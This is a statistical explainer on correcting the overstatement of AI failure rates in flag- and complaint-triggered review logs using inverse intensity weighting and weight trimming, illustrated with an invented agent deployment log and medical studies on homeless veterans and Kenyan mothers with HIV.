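# Estimating AI failure rates from failure-triggered logs and reports: inverse intensity weighting and weight trimming

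## Why failure-triggered records overstate failure, and how weighting corrects them

Inverse intensity weighting estimates an average from observations whose timing depends on the values being measured. It weights each observation in inverse proportion to how likely an observation was at that moment. Biostatisticians developed it for clinic records, because patients visit more often when they are ill, so a plain average over visits makes them look sicker than they usually are.

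Records of AI misbehaviour have the same defect. A chatbot conversation often reaches a reviewer because an automatic filter flagged it or the user complained, and it reaches the public because a journalist found it newsworthy. These events are more likely when the model has misbehaved. The share of failures among recorded cases therefore overstates the failure rate, meaning the share of all use, recorded or not, in which the model misbehaves.

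Failure-triggered records multiply the true odds of failure (failures divided by successes) by the chance that a failure is recorded divided by the chance that a success is recorded. Suppose a model fails in 2% of conversations. If a failure is ten times as likely as a success to be recorded, failures make up about 17% of the record. If it is a hundred times as likely, they make up about 67%, even though the model's failure rate is still 2%. Collecting more records in the same way makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

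*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed language model for which user ratings implied that 34% of answers were satisfactory. The corrected estimate was 83%. Both figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. In medicine, *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular observation times* (Pullenayegum) mentions a study of HIV-positive mothers in which failing to account for the extra visits of unwell women doubled the apparent prevalence of pneumonia.

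Auditing a random sample of conversations avoids the problem. Weighting is for cases where only flags and complaints are available, or where there are too few audits to rely on. Lin, Scharfstein and Rosenheck (2004), in *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular, outcome‐dependent follow‐up*, proposed inverse intensity weighting for studies whose subjects miss appointments or choose when to come. Buzkova and Lumley (2005), in *Longitudinal Data Analysis for Generalized Linear Models under Irregular, Biased Sampling*, gave a simpler version, which most later work follows. The published applications are medical, and using the method on AI logs is a proposal. The nearest published work is by Morandi and Viswanathan, who tried inverse probability weighting, a simpler related method, on simulated chatbot feedback. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling*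 (2026) describes work at Pinterest, where the team sets the sampling probabilities and so doesn't need to estimate them.

### The observation process and its intensity

The unit of analysis is anything one can follow over time, such as a user account or an autonomous agent that runs for weeks. For each unit the method uses five quantities:

- Y(t), the outcome: 1 if the model is misbehaving at time t and 0 if it is not. It has a value at every moment of use, seen or unseen.
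- N(t), the number of observations of the unit up to time t. Statisticians call this a counting process. Its increment dN(t) is 1 at the instant of an observation and 0 otherwise.
- X(t), whatever the analyst wants to break the failure rate down by, such as model version. For a single overall rate, X is just the constant 1.
- Z(t), whatever drives the looking: earlier flags, complaints in the past day, the type of account, the verdicts of previous reviews.
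- C, the time at which follow-up of the unit ends.

An observation has to include a judgment of what the model did, so N(t) should go up only when somebody has made that judgment. *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (Du, Shi and Mukherjee, 2025) separates two events that most work on irregular visits treats as one: the patient's visit and the recording of the measurement of interest. Among 26,442 patients in a Michigan biobank, 90.5% had at least one visit over five years, but only 40.8% had a glucose reading. A flagged conversation that sits unread in a queue is like a visit without a glucose reading.

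The intensity is the chance per unit of time that an observation occurs, given what is known up to that moment. An account with an intensity of 0.02 per hour has roughly a 2% chance of a review in the next hour. Buzkova and Lumley use a proportional model:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) exp(γ′Z(t))

Here λ₀(t) is a baseline that all units share at time t. It rises when the company hires reviewers and falls at weekends. γ is a list of coefficients, one for each item in Z, and γ′Z(t) is the sum of the items, each multiplied by its coefficient. The exponential turns that sum into a multiplier on the baseline. If a complaint in the past day triples the chance of a review, its coefficient is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10.

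The inverse intensity weight of an observation at time t is then

w(t) = h(X(t)) / exp(γ′Z(t))

where h is any positive function of X; for now, take it to be 1. A review that follows a complaint gets a weight of one third, and a review of an account without a complaint gets a weight of 1. Pullenayegum compares this with survey weighting: the data contain too many observations from high-intensity moments, so each of them should count for less.

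Adding recent complaints to the outcome model as another explanatory variable would change what is being estimated. Buzkova and Lumley illustrate this with air pollution and lung function. People having an asthma attack seek medical help more often and have worse lung function, so clinic data exaggerate the link between pollution and poor lung function in the general public. Adjusting for asthma attacks in the outcome model would remove the distortion, but the result would describe how pollution relates to lung function among people in the same asthmatic state. Their rule is to choose X, the variables in the outcome model, on scientific grounds and Z, the variables in the observation model, to predict the observations well. Similarly, adjusting for recent complaints would give a developer a model version's failure rate among accounts with the same recent complaint history, when the developer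 wants its overall failure rate.

### Fitting the weights

Nobody hands the analyst γ. Buzkova and Lumley estimate it by solving

Σ ∫ {Z(t) − Z̄(t; γ)} dN(t) = 0

where the sum runs over units and the integral over time. Because dN(t) is zero except at observations, the integral just adds up one term per observation. Each term compares the history of the unit under observation with Z̄, the average history of all units still under follow-up at that instant, in which each unit counts in proportion to exp(γ′Z). If reviewers keep landing on accounts with more recent complaints than this average, the coefficient for complaints is too low and has to rise.

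The same equation arises in the Cox proportional hazards model, the standard tool for survival data, when it is extended to events that can happen to the same unit repeatedly. Ordinary software can therefore fit the model, for example the function coxph in R. The usual Cox standard errors for γ are not valid here, because the model for observation times rests on weaker assumptions. For the standard error of the final estimate, Buzkova and Lumley give their own formula and suggest the bootstrap as an alternative.

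Pullenayegum describes a data set with one row for each stretch of time between observations, giving the unit's history as it stood before the stretch ended, plus a last row for the time from the final observation to the end of follow-up. If a patient's last visit is at eighteen months and follow-up stops at two years, the six months without a visit are information about the intensity. A data set built from an AI log should therefore also include accounts nobody ever reviewed, because γ cannot be estimated from flagged conversations alone, however many there are.

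Pullenayegum's worked example has 59 premature infants on an anti-seizure drug, with a median of three blood tests per infant. The last measured drug concentration significantly predicted the timing of the next test, but birth weight and condition at birth did not. Past outcomes often drive later observations, so the verdict of the last review is an obvious candidate for Z.

The baseline λ₀(t) multiplies every unit's intensity equally at any instant, so it cancels from the average Z̄. The method of Lin and colleagues, as Buzkova and Lumley describe it, needed a smoothed estimate of the baseline, and avoiding that estimate was much of the simplification. The resulting weights are only relative. One observation might count three times as much as another, but the weights do not give the hours of use that either represents.

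The normalised estimate divides the weighted number of failures by the sum of the weights, Σ wY / Σ w. It needs only relative weights, because any factor common to all the weights cancels. The known-total estimate divides the weighted number of failures by the known total amount of use, so a common factor does not cancel and the estimate requires the absolute intensity, including its baseline.

Dropping the baseline can also bias the estimate when the failure rate drifts. Suppose the rate is 1% before an update and 3% after it, with equal use in both periods, and reviewers work twice as fast after the update. Relative weights leave the second period with twice the influence of the first, so the normalised estimate is 2.3% instead of the true average of 2%. Including time in X and then averaging the fitted rates over actual use corrects this. Buzkova and Lumley include time as a smooth curve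 in their analysis of homelessness data.

Buzkova and Lumley recommend h(X) = exp(δ′X), where δ comes from a second intensity model that uses only X. The resulting weight, which they call stabilised, varies less because it corrects only for the part of the intensity that X does not explain. If X explains everything, the weights all become 1. Pullenayegum instead uses "stabilised" for weights from which the baseline has cancelled. Stabilising by X has no effect on the estimate of a single overall failure rate, because h is then a constant. It also doesn't help with separate rates for each model version, because h is the same for every observation of a version and cancels within it. For developers who want those rates and find a few enormous weights in their log, the usual remedy is trimming.

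### Why the weighted equation is right on average

For a model of the mean outcome μ, which depends on X, the weighted estimate solves

Σ X w (Y − μ) = 0

with one term for each observation. (This is the form for a linear or logistic model; others have an extra factor.) If X is the constant 1, the solution is μ = Σ wY / Σ w, the normalised estimate again. The estimate is sound if the left side averages zero at the true μ. At any moment t during follow-up, the argument runs:

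E[(Y − μ) · h/exp(γ′Z) · dN | X]

= E[(Y − μ) · h/exp(γ′Z) · E(dN | Z, X, Y) | X]

= E[(Y − μ) · h/exp(γ′Z) · λ₀(t) exp(γ′Z) dt | X]

= h · λ₀(t) dt · E[Y − μ | X] = 0

The first step averages over whether an observation happens, holding the history and the current outcome fixed. The next step replaces that average with the intensity, which is valid only if the intensity doesn't depend on the current outcome Y once Z is known. The exponential in the intensity then cancels the exponential in the weight, leaving the average gap between the outcome and its mean. Without the weight, exp(γ′Z) would stay inside the expectation, so moments with a high intensity would count for more. If failures also tend to happen at those moments, the average would be above zero.

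Buzkova and Lumley checked this on simulated data built to satisfy the assumptions, with 20 to 500 individuals and 1,000 data sets for each set-up. For a true coefficient of 1, the weighted analysis had an average error of at most 0.08, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94 to 96% of the time. The unweighted analysis consistently overestimated the coefficient.

### What has to be true

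Tompkins (2025), in *Advances in the Analysis of Irregular Longitudinal Data Using Inverse Intensity Weighting*, compared published lists of the method's assumptions and found inconsistencies, and also noted that few peer-reviewed papers examine the method. Five conditions matter for an AI log.

The proof assumes sequential ignorability, which means that, given the recorded history, whether anyone looks now does not depend on what is happening now. This condition holds if a reviewer opens an account's latest conversation because the account drew two complaints last week, but not if the user presses the report button because the answer on the screen is wrong. Statisticians also call the condition "visiting at random", and *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* (2023) notes that the observed data cannot verify it.

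Morandi and Viswanathan took 10,232 language-model answers that GPT-4 had already scored, hid the scores, and simulated users who rate only some answers. When the chance of a rating depended on the topic alone, the raw error was only 2.5 percentage points, and weighting by topic reduced it to 0.2. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied users on the same topic. The true failure rate was 37.5%, but the raw ratings implied 74%, and weighting lowered that estimate only to 62%.

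A better formula will not close that gap, because for each topic the log holds only two numbers, the count of ratings and the count of positive ones, while there are three unknowns: the quality of the answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed plausible values for the response rates and got within 8 points of the true failure rate, but their interval ran from 28 to 62%. This result somewhat overstates the accuracy of the approach, because they centred the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, exactly the average of the range from which their simulation drew it. They also suggest checking the corrected estimate more directly by comparing it with a small set of interactions that people have judged, which is a random audit if the set is chosen at random.

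Positivity requires that every kind of use have some chance of being observed. Suppose a company's contracts with its business customers forbid it to read their conversations. Those conversations have an observation intensity of zero, and weighting other people's conversations cannot correct for their absence unless one assumes that the AI behaves the same way in both. Tompkins, Dubin and Wallace (2024), in *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting*, list positivity for medical treatments but not for observations. Positivity of observation may so often go unmentioned because exp(γ′Z) is never zero, so the fitted model assigns a positive intensity even to accounts that nobody can open. The analyst has to find such accounts by asking how the monitoring works.

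The intensity model also has to be correct. If the first complaint makes a review much more likely and the fifth adds nothing, a model in which each complaint multiplies the intensity by the same factor will produce weights that are far too small for the accounts with the most complaints. Tompkins and colleagues report that in earlier simulations by Coulombe, Moodie and Platt, a version of the method that also corrects for non-random treatment was extremely sensitive to non-linear effects left out of the model. One way to rely less on the fitted intensity is to choose weights that directly balance the histories of observed and unobserved moments. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) lists these balancing weights among the current options.

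Next, the history Z must be known at all times for every unit under follow-up, not just the one under review. This is hard for clinics, because a patient's blood pressure is unknown between visits. The common fix is to carry the last value forward, although Buzkova and Lumley warn that approximating Z biases the estimate. Some histories are easier to track in a deployment log, because software can record the number of complaints or the length of a session for every account, reviewed or not. But if a reviewer learns the difficulty of the user's task only by reading the conversation, difficulty cannot go into Z, even if it drives both failures and flags.

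Finally, follow-up must not end because of the outcome. Users who get a harmful or useless answer may cancel their accounts, which is called informative dropout. The remaining accounts are then mostly those the model served well, so the estimated failure rate is too low. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one from failure-triggered records, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel. *Inverse-intensity weighted generalized estimating equations with irregularly measured longitudinal data* (2025) extends the model of observation times to cases in which the outcome influences dropout.

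### Large weights, trimming and effective sample size

Even when all five conditions hold, the estimate can be very unstable, because a moment with a tiny intensity seldom appears in the log and gets a huge weight when it does. Pullenayegum describes an alternative use of the weights that shows the problem. The analyst keeps each observation with a probability proportional to its weight, analyses the ones kept, and repeats this many times. If one observation has an enormous weight, the analyst discards almost all the others.

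The standard summary of this loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If outcomes are independent and equally variable, a weighted average of them is exactly as precise as a plain average of n_eff observations, where n_eff is the effective sample size. Equal weights give n_eff = n. If 99 observations have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, n_eff is 8.5.

Trimming lowers every weight above a cut-off to the cut-off but keeps the observations in the data. Some authors call this truncation. Analysts often set the cut-off at a percentile of the weights, such as the 95th. The usual reason for trimming is to reduce variance in exchange for some bias. Capping the weight of 50 at 5 raises the effective sample size from 8.5 to 87.

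Suppose that 30 of the 99 ordinary observations are failures. If the heavy observation is a success, the normalised estimate of the failure rate is 20% before trimming and 29% after. If it is a failure, the estimate is 54% before trimming and 34% after. Trimming makes the estimate more stable, because the outcome of the heavy observation now changes it by 5 percentage points instead of 34.

Lowering one weight by d changes the normalised estimate p by d(p − Y) / (Σ w − d), where Σ w is the sum before the change. Trimming a success therefore raises the estimate, and trimming a failure lowers it. In a failure-triggered log, the largest weights belong to records that somebody reviewed even though nothing had prompted a review. Most of these are presumably successes, so capping their weights biases the estimate upwards, towards the raw share of failures, and undoes part of the correction. The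 known-total estimate has a fixed denominator, so trimming can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

A large effective sample size is not evidence that weighting has removed the bias. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether language models use the reasoning they write out. In these tests, evaluators keep only the problems that the model answered correctly. The study weighted each of those problems by the inverse of its chance of a correct answer, estimated from the number of steps in the problem. The largest weight was 3.83 and the effective sample size was 472, without any trimming. The weighted estimate was 0.564, compared with 0.507 measured on all problems, so weighting had removed only 23% of the original gap.

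## A constructed deployment log, worked through in numbers

The following deployment log is invented, so we know its true failure rate and can check every estimate against it. A company runs autonomous agents for 1,000,000 agent-hours. The agent misbehaves in some of those hours, and reviewers look at a small share of all hours.

At the start of each hour, every agent is placed in one of three groups based on the log so far. An agent is "recently failing" if a reviewer confirmed a failure in the past day, "warned" if there was only a flag or complaint in that time, and "quiet" otherwise. Reviewers choose which hours to review based only on the agent's group, so sequential ignorability holds, which means that within a group, they are no more likely to review an hour with a failure than any other hour.

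| Group | Hours | Failure rate | Failing hours | Chance of review per hour | Reviews | Failures found | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 980,000 | 0.02% | 196 | 0.001 | 980 | 0.196 | 1,000 |
| Warned | 19,000 | 1% | 190 | 0.1 | 1,900 | 19 | 10 |
| Recently failing | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 0.8 | 800 | 240 | 1.25 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.0686% | 686 | | 3,680 | 259.196 | |

The counts of reviews and failures found are averages over many such logs. Failures make up about 7.0% of the reviews, roughly 100 times the true rate of 0.0686%.

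The weight of a review is one divided by the chance of a review in that group. Weighting the failures found gives

0.196 × 1,000 + 19 × 10 + 240 × 1.25 = 196 + 190 + 300 = 686

which is the true number of failing hours. The weights of all 3,680 reviews add up to 1,000,000, the true number of hours. On these averages, the normalised estimate and the known-total estimate therefore both equal 0.0686%.

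### A single quiet failure triples the estimate

The estimate is right on average, but almost no single log gives the right value. Reviewers find an average of 0.196 failures in the quiet group, but the count in any one log is a whole number. In 82% of logs they find none, and the estimate is about 0.049%. In 16% they find exactly one, which counts as 1,000 failing hours and raises the estimate to about 0.149%. In the remaining 2% they find two or more.

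The variance formula in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) shows where the instability comes from. For the known-total estimate, each failing hour adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated number of failing hours, where p is its chance of review. A failing hour adds 999 if it is quiet, 9 if warned and 0.25 if recently failing. Quiet hours account for 29% of the failing hours but 99% of the variance. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.044 percentage points, about 65% of the failure rate.

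An analyst with only one log may not notice this. If reviewers have found no quiet failures, the usual standard error reflects only the other two groups, and the 95% confidence interval, about 0.041% to 0.057%, excludes the true rate. Something like this happens in about four logs out of five. A more careful analyst would recognize that finding no failures in 980 reviews is compatible with any quiet failure rate up to about 0.3%, fifteen times the true quiet rate. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.35%.

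Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the known total is a common way to steady an estimate. Khan and Ugander use the standard names, Horvitz–Thompson for the known-total estimate and Hájek for the normalised one. They illustrate the difference with ten units whose outcomes all equal 1. One unit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being observed, and each of the others has a chance of one half. If four of the ordinary units are observed, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 0.8. If the rare unit is observed as well, that estimate rises to about 10,000. The Hájek estimate stays at 1 because the rare unit's huge weight enters both the numerator and the denominator.

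Normalising doesn't help in the invented log. A quiet failure adds 1,000 to a numerator of about 490, but the denominator is already about 1,000,000. If the analyst knows the review chances in advance, the standard deviations of the normalised and unnormalised estimates differ by less than 0.1%. If the analyst estimates each chance by dividing a group's reviews by its hours, the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000 and the two estimates are identical.

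*Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, points out that the normalised estimate is slightly biased and that the bias could be large if weights and outcomes are strongly related. In the invented log, the bias is less than 0.1% of the failure rate, so normalising does no harm here either. The choice of denominator starts to matter only when the analyst trims the weights.

### What the effective sample size measures

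The effective sample size of the log is 1,000,000² / 980,191,250, or about 1,020. Taken at face value, this means the 3,680 reviews give an estimate about as precise as 1,020 hours chosen at random would.

That is too pessimistic for the failure rate. *balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting biased samples, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. If agents spent half their time writing code in every group, 1,020 would be the right figure for estimating the share of hours spent on code. But failures are concentrated in the groups that reviewers cover most densely, so the log estimates the failure rate as precisely as a random audit of about 3,500 hours would.

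Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the formula does not include the outcome. The same weights can therefore work well for estimating one quantity and very badly for another.

The failure is so rare that even 3,500 random hours would contain only 2.4 failures on average. A random audit of 3,680 hours, the same number as in the log, would be slightly more precise than the weighted estimate and would not depend on sequential ignorability. The targeted reviews find 259 failures instead of an expected 2.5, but nearly all of the extra ones are in groups whose failure rates were not the main source of uncertainty.

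### Trimming at the 95th percentile

Tompkins and colleagues recommend capping the largest 5% of weights at the 95th percentile when the method also corrects for non-random treatment.

Capping the weights at their 95th percentile changes nothing in the invented log, because quiet reviews make up 27% of all reviews and all have the top weight of 1,000. The 74th percentile is also 1,000, but the 73rd is 10. Capping the weights at 10 raises the average normalised estimate from about 0.07% to 1.65%. An analyst who tried several cut-offs would see either no effect or a 24-fold increase.

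Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, warn that without guidance on the best cut-off, analysts could use trimming to get the result they want. They tried trimming at every percentile from the 99th down to the 50th on simulated medical data, where the weights corrected for differences between treated and untreated patients. When the model behind the weights left out important interactions and nonlinear terms, trimming at the 87th percentile cut the bias from 30.3% to 6.5%. When the model was correct, trimming did little to reduce bias, and in every case too much trimming increased it substantially. They advise analysts to improve the model for the weights and rely less on trimming. The weights in the invented log are exactly right, so trimming has no model error to offset.

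If the company cuts its reviews of quiet hours to 1 in 10,000, reviewers look at 98 quiet hours on average, each with a weight of 10,000, and the total number of reviews falls to 2,798. Without trimming, the estimate is still right on average but even less stable. It is about 0.049% in 98% of logs and about 1.05% when reviewers catch a quiet failure.

Quiet reviews are now only 3.5% of the total, so the 95th percentile falls among the warned reviews and the rule caps every weight at 10. The table shows the effects of this cap and some others, using average counts.

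| Highest weight allowed | Normalised estimate | Known-total estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no trimming) | 0.069% | 0.069% | 102 |
| 1,000 | 0.43% | 0.051% | 142 |
| 100 | 1.65% | 0.049% | 758 |
| 10 (95th percentile) | 2.34% | 0.049% | 2,189 |
| 1.25 (all weights equal) | 9.26% | 0.032% | 2,798 |

With the 95th-percentile cap, the normalised estimate is 34 times the true failure rate, and the known-total estimate is 29% too low. Yet the cap raises the effective sample size from 102 to 2,189, so effective sample size alone is a misleading measure of how well the cap works.

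### Why the two estimates err in opposite directions

The cap reduces the hours represented by the 98 quiet reviews from 980,000 to 980. The numerator loses almost all of the 196 failing hours in the quiet group, so it falls by 29%, from 686 to about 490. The sum of the weights falls by 98%, from 1,000,000 to 20,980.

The known-total estimate still divides by 1,000,000, so it falls by 29%, as the numerator does. In effect, it counts nearly all quiet hours as successes. The normalised estimate divides by 20,980, and its denominator has shrunk far more than its numerator. The result is the failure rate for a different mix of use, in which 91% of hours are warned and 5% are quiet, compared with 98% quiet in the real mix.

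*Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* describes the same problem in simulated survival studies. Capping the weights made the estimated survival curves less variable but biased them, because the patients whose weights were reduced had rare but informative combinations of characteristics. The paper warns that capping can change the quantity being estimated.

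Trimming the weights can undo most of a correction. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) covers 7,726 hospital tests for respiratory viruses, of which 12.72% were positive. Among the 4,608 cases that also had a result for CK-MB, a marker of heart damage, 8.01% were positive. Weighting those cases by the inverse of their chance of having a CK-MB result raised the estimate to 11.06%. Capping the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles lowered it to 8.61%, which removed 80% of the correction. For two other blood tests, the capped estimate was lower than the unweighted share.

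In both the hospital data and the invented log, the cap moves the estimate back towards the raw share. This lowered the estimate in the hospital data but raises the normalised estimate in the invented log. Only 2.3% of the hospital's paediatric cases had a CK-MB result, so the largest weights presumably belonged mostly to children, and nearly half of the paediatric cases were positive. In the invented log, the largest weights belong to quiet hours, when failures almost never occur.

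### When a capped estimate is still useful

There is a case for capping the weights in the known-total estimate. With quiet reviews at 1 in 10,000, a cap of 10 reduces the typical error (the root of the average squared error) from 0.14 percentage points to 0.02. The cap prevents the rare jump to 1.05% and doesn't change the estimate in the other 98% of logs, where no failure has a weight above 10. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) also finds that a threshold can make the known-total estimate substantially more accurate at the cost of a small bias, but it doesn't settle how best to choose the threshold. For the normalised estimate, however, the same cap makes the typical error about 16 times as large.

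However, the capped known-total estimate barely changes with the quiet group's failure rate. If that rate rose tenfold, to 0.2%, the true overall rate would rise from 0.069% to 0.245%, but the capped estimate would rise only from 0.0490% to 0.0492%. A developer who used this estimate to monitor a new model version would miss the deterioration.

A larger log also weakens the case for the cap, because it reduces the variance of the untrimmed estimate but not the bias from the cap. Beyond about 51 million agent-hours, the untrimmed estimate has the smaller typical error. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* found a similar pattern in simulations of treatment effects. Light truncation helped whenever the model for the weights was correct. Heavier truncation often helped too, but under some conditions it left a lasting bias that led to larger errors in samples of 5,000.

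*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) offers a way to report what a limit on the weights leaves out. It uses past data from the search engine Bing to estimate how a change to Bing's advertising system would have performed. It sets every weight at or above the limit to zero and keeps the known total as the denominator. Since the outcome cannot be negative, the result is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The upper bound adds the missing share of the total weight, multiplied by the largest possible outcome.

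In practice, the paper sets the limit at the fifth-largest weight. When quiet reviews are scarce, that weight is 10,000, so the rule drops all 98 quiet reviews. The remaining weights add up to 20,000 hours, so 98% of use is missing. The lower bound on the failure rate is 0.049%, and without further assumptions the upper bound is about 98%. If the analyst assumes that quiet hours fail no more often than warned ones, and so at most 1% of the time, the upper bound falls to about 1.03%.

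This range is too wide for most purposes, but it correctly reflects how little information the log contains about quiet use. According to the paper, one should respond to a wide gap between these bounds by changing how the data are collected, and to ordinary sampling error by collecting more data of the same kind. The paper also warns that dividing by the sum of the weights gives wrong results when the data cover some conditions poorly.

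In a test on 22 million pages of search results, the method's predictions closely matched what happened when Bing made one of the changes. That test randomised the relevant setting, so the data covered the conditions in question. The invented log doesn't include such data for the quiet group.

### When the failure itself triggers the review

All the calculations so far assume that reviewers choose hours by group alone. The next one uses the first set of review chances, except that a failing quiet hour is 50 times as likely to be reviewed as any other quiet hour, perhaps because users report the failure as it happens. Its chance of review is then 0.05 instead of 0.001.

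Reviewers now find 9.8 quiet failures on average instead of 0.196. The number of quiet reviews barely changes, from 980 to about 990. Dividing 980,000 hours by 990 reviews gives a weight of about 990, so the 9.8 failures count as about 9,705 failing hours. Adding 490 for the other two groups gives an estimate of 1.02%, about 15 times the true rate. The estimate also looks more trustworthy, because it no longer depends on a single failure. Its 95% confidence interval, about 0.4% to 1.6%, is entirely well above the true rate.

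The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the log, because the average counts would be the same if the quiet failure rate were 0.99% and reviewers chose quiet hours without regard to failure. Better modelling cannot distinguish the two cases because, as *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data* points out, the outcome is known only when somebody was observing. The analyst can only assume a range of values for the factor of 50 or get other data.

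Trimming cannot correct the estimate. The 95th-percentile rule again changes nothing, because quiet reviews still make up 27% of the total. Lower caps make the normalised estimate worse. A cap of 10 gives 1.97%, and no choice of cap brings it below 1.02%.

With a cap of 20, the known-total estimate happens to equal the true rate, 0.0686%, because a failing quiet hour has a true review chance of 0.05, and 1/0.05 is 20. But choosing that cap requires knowing the factor that can't be estimated from the log. A cap of 100 would give 0.147%, and if reviewers had ignored the current outcome, a cap of 20 would give 0.049%.

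A small audit of 1,000 randomly chosen quiet hours would expose the problem. If the quiet failure rate were 0.99%, the company would expect to find about ten failures and would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding none. At the true rate of 0.02%, it would find none about 82% of the time.

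## Homelessness and HIV studies: where the correction changed the answer

Unlike the invented log, real studies have no known failure rate to check an estimate against, so they can show how much weighting changes the estimate but not, by themselves, whether the result is correct. Lokku, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Summarizing the extent of visit irregularity in longitudinal data*, give two examples of a large change, one from a trial of help for homeless American veterans and the other from a study of pneumonia among Kenyan mothers with HIV.

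### The homelessness trial

In 1992 the US housing and veterans' departments set up a programme that combined rent vouchers with case management. Researchers randomly assigned 460 homeless veterans, all with a major psychiatric disorder or an alcohol or drug disorder, to three groups: 182 got vouchers and a case manager, 90 got a case manager only, and 188 got standard services. The main outcome was the percentage of days homeless in the past three months.

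Interviewers planned to see each veteran every three months, but many missed interviews and came at other times. Veterans averaged about six visits over 48 months, instead of the 16 planned.

Lin and colleagues used this trial to illustrate inverse intensity weighting. According to Lokku and colleagues, veterans with more homelessness tended to visit more often. Without weighting, the group with only a case manager had 0.71% more days homeless than the standard group, but with weighting it had 1.64% fewer. If these are percentages of a 90-day period, the estimate changed from about two thirds of a day more to about a day and a half less.

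Buzkova and Lumley reanalysed the trial with their simpler version of the method. Their intensity model included the treatment group, the veteran's income, benefits and quality of life at the start, the last recorded percentage of days homeless, and the number of visits so far. The table shows their results converted to odds ratios for being homeless, compared with standard services. A ratio below 1 means less homelessness.

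| Group | Unweighted odds ratio (95% interval) | Weighted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers and case manager | 0.46 (0.31 to 0.69) | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.62) |
| Case manager only | 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | 0.97 (0.63 to 1.51) |

Weighting again changed the sign of the estimated effect of case management, but neither estimate is distinguishable from no effect. The vouchers clearly reduced homelessness with or without weights. Weighting also raised the standard error for the case-management group by 37%.

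The reanalysis gives only weak evidence that homelessness itself made veterans more likely to attend visits. The coefficient for the last recorded percentage of days homeless is 0.001, with a standard error of 0.001, so a veteran who was homeless throughout the previous period had about a 10% higher visit intensity than one housed throughout. Treatment group mattered more. Before any follow-up visits, veterans with vouchers had a 43% higher intensity than those with standard services.

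Buzkova and Lumley conclude that homeless veterans were over-represented to different degrees in different groups, which is why weighting could change the comparison between groups. If the degree had been the same in every group, the distortion would have largely cancelled out in that comparison.

The researchers also treated all 460 veterans as still under follow-up for the full 48 months, so a veteran who disappeared for good after six months counts as someone who kept missing interviews. If the veterans who disappeared were mostly living on the street, and nothing in their records predicted it, the weights cannot correct for their absence.

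The trial provides little evidence about trimming because its weights didn't vary much. The fitted intensities differ by a factor of at most about 2.3, leaving aside income and quality of life, whose coefficients are very uncertain. In the invented log, the chance of review differed by a factor of 800 between groups.

### Pneumonia among mothers with HIV

Buzkova, Brown and John-Stewart (2010) estimated how common pneumonia was among Kenyan mothers with HIV. Lokku and colleagues report that the estimate was 2.89% without a correction for visit timing and 1.48% with one.

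The HIV study is a closer parallel to estimating an AI failure rate than the homelessness trial is. Its outcome is either present or absent and is uncommon, and the aim is to estimate how common it is overall. Because the study doesn't compare groups, bias can't cancel out between them. A mother who comes to the clinic between appointments because she feels ill is like a user who reports a bad answer, and a scheduled appointment is like a routine review.

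The uncorrected figure is what we would expect if a mother were about twice as likely to be seen when she had pneumonia as when she did not. Selection in AI records may be far stronger, and this study provides no evidence that weighting can correct for selection that strong.

The corrected figure is also open to doubt. Lokku and colleagues warn that visits that patients initiate may violate sequential ignorability, because the reasons for them usually do not appear in the earlier record. If many mothers came in because of a cough that had started that morning, 1.48% is probably still too high.

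Few medical researchers have followed these examples. *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* (Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 44 studies published between 2005 and 2015. In 38 of them, too little was reported for a reader to tell whether visit times were informative. Visit times were informative in the other six, but only one used a method designed for the problem, inverse intensity weighting. The problem may not be universal, even though all six had it, because a study that reports what predicted its visits is easier to classify as having it.

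Farzanfar and colleagues suspect that most researchers are unaware of the bias, but some statisticians know the method well and doubt that it works.

### Which results are biased if one ignores the visits?

In *Biased and unbiased estimation in longitudinal studies with informative visit processes*, McCulloch, Neuhaus and Olin (2016) begin by asking which results are wrong when an analyst ignores the visit process.

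They assume the analyst fits a mixed model, a common tool for repeated measurements. A mixed model gives each patient a personal baseline, and often a personal trend over time, and treats these as random draws from a normal distribution. Let b be the difference between a patient's baseline and the average, with variance σ². Suppose the chance of an observation is proportional to exp(γb), so that patients with a high b appear more often when γ is positive. Among the observed measurements, b is still normally distributed with variance σ², but its mean is γσ² instead of 0.

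The estimated average level is therefore too high by γσ². If patients also differ in their trends, and the chance of a visit depends on those differences, the estimated average trend is wrong as well. But the estimated difference between treated and untreated groups is still right, because both groups shift by the same amount.

This formula allows probabilities above 1, so McCulloch and colleagues also ran simulations with a more realistic one, using 3,000 patients per data set. Estimates of the average level and the trend over time were badly biased. Estimates of the treatment's effects on both had little bias, though there was a slight bias when selection was very strong. Results for yes-or-no outcomes were similar.

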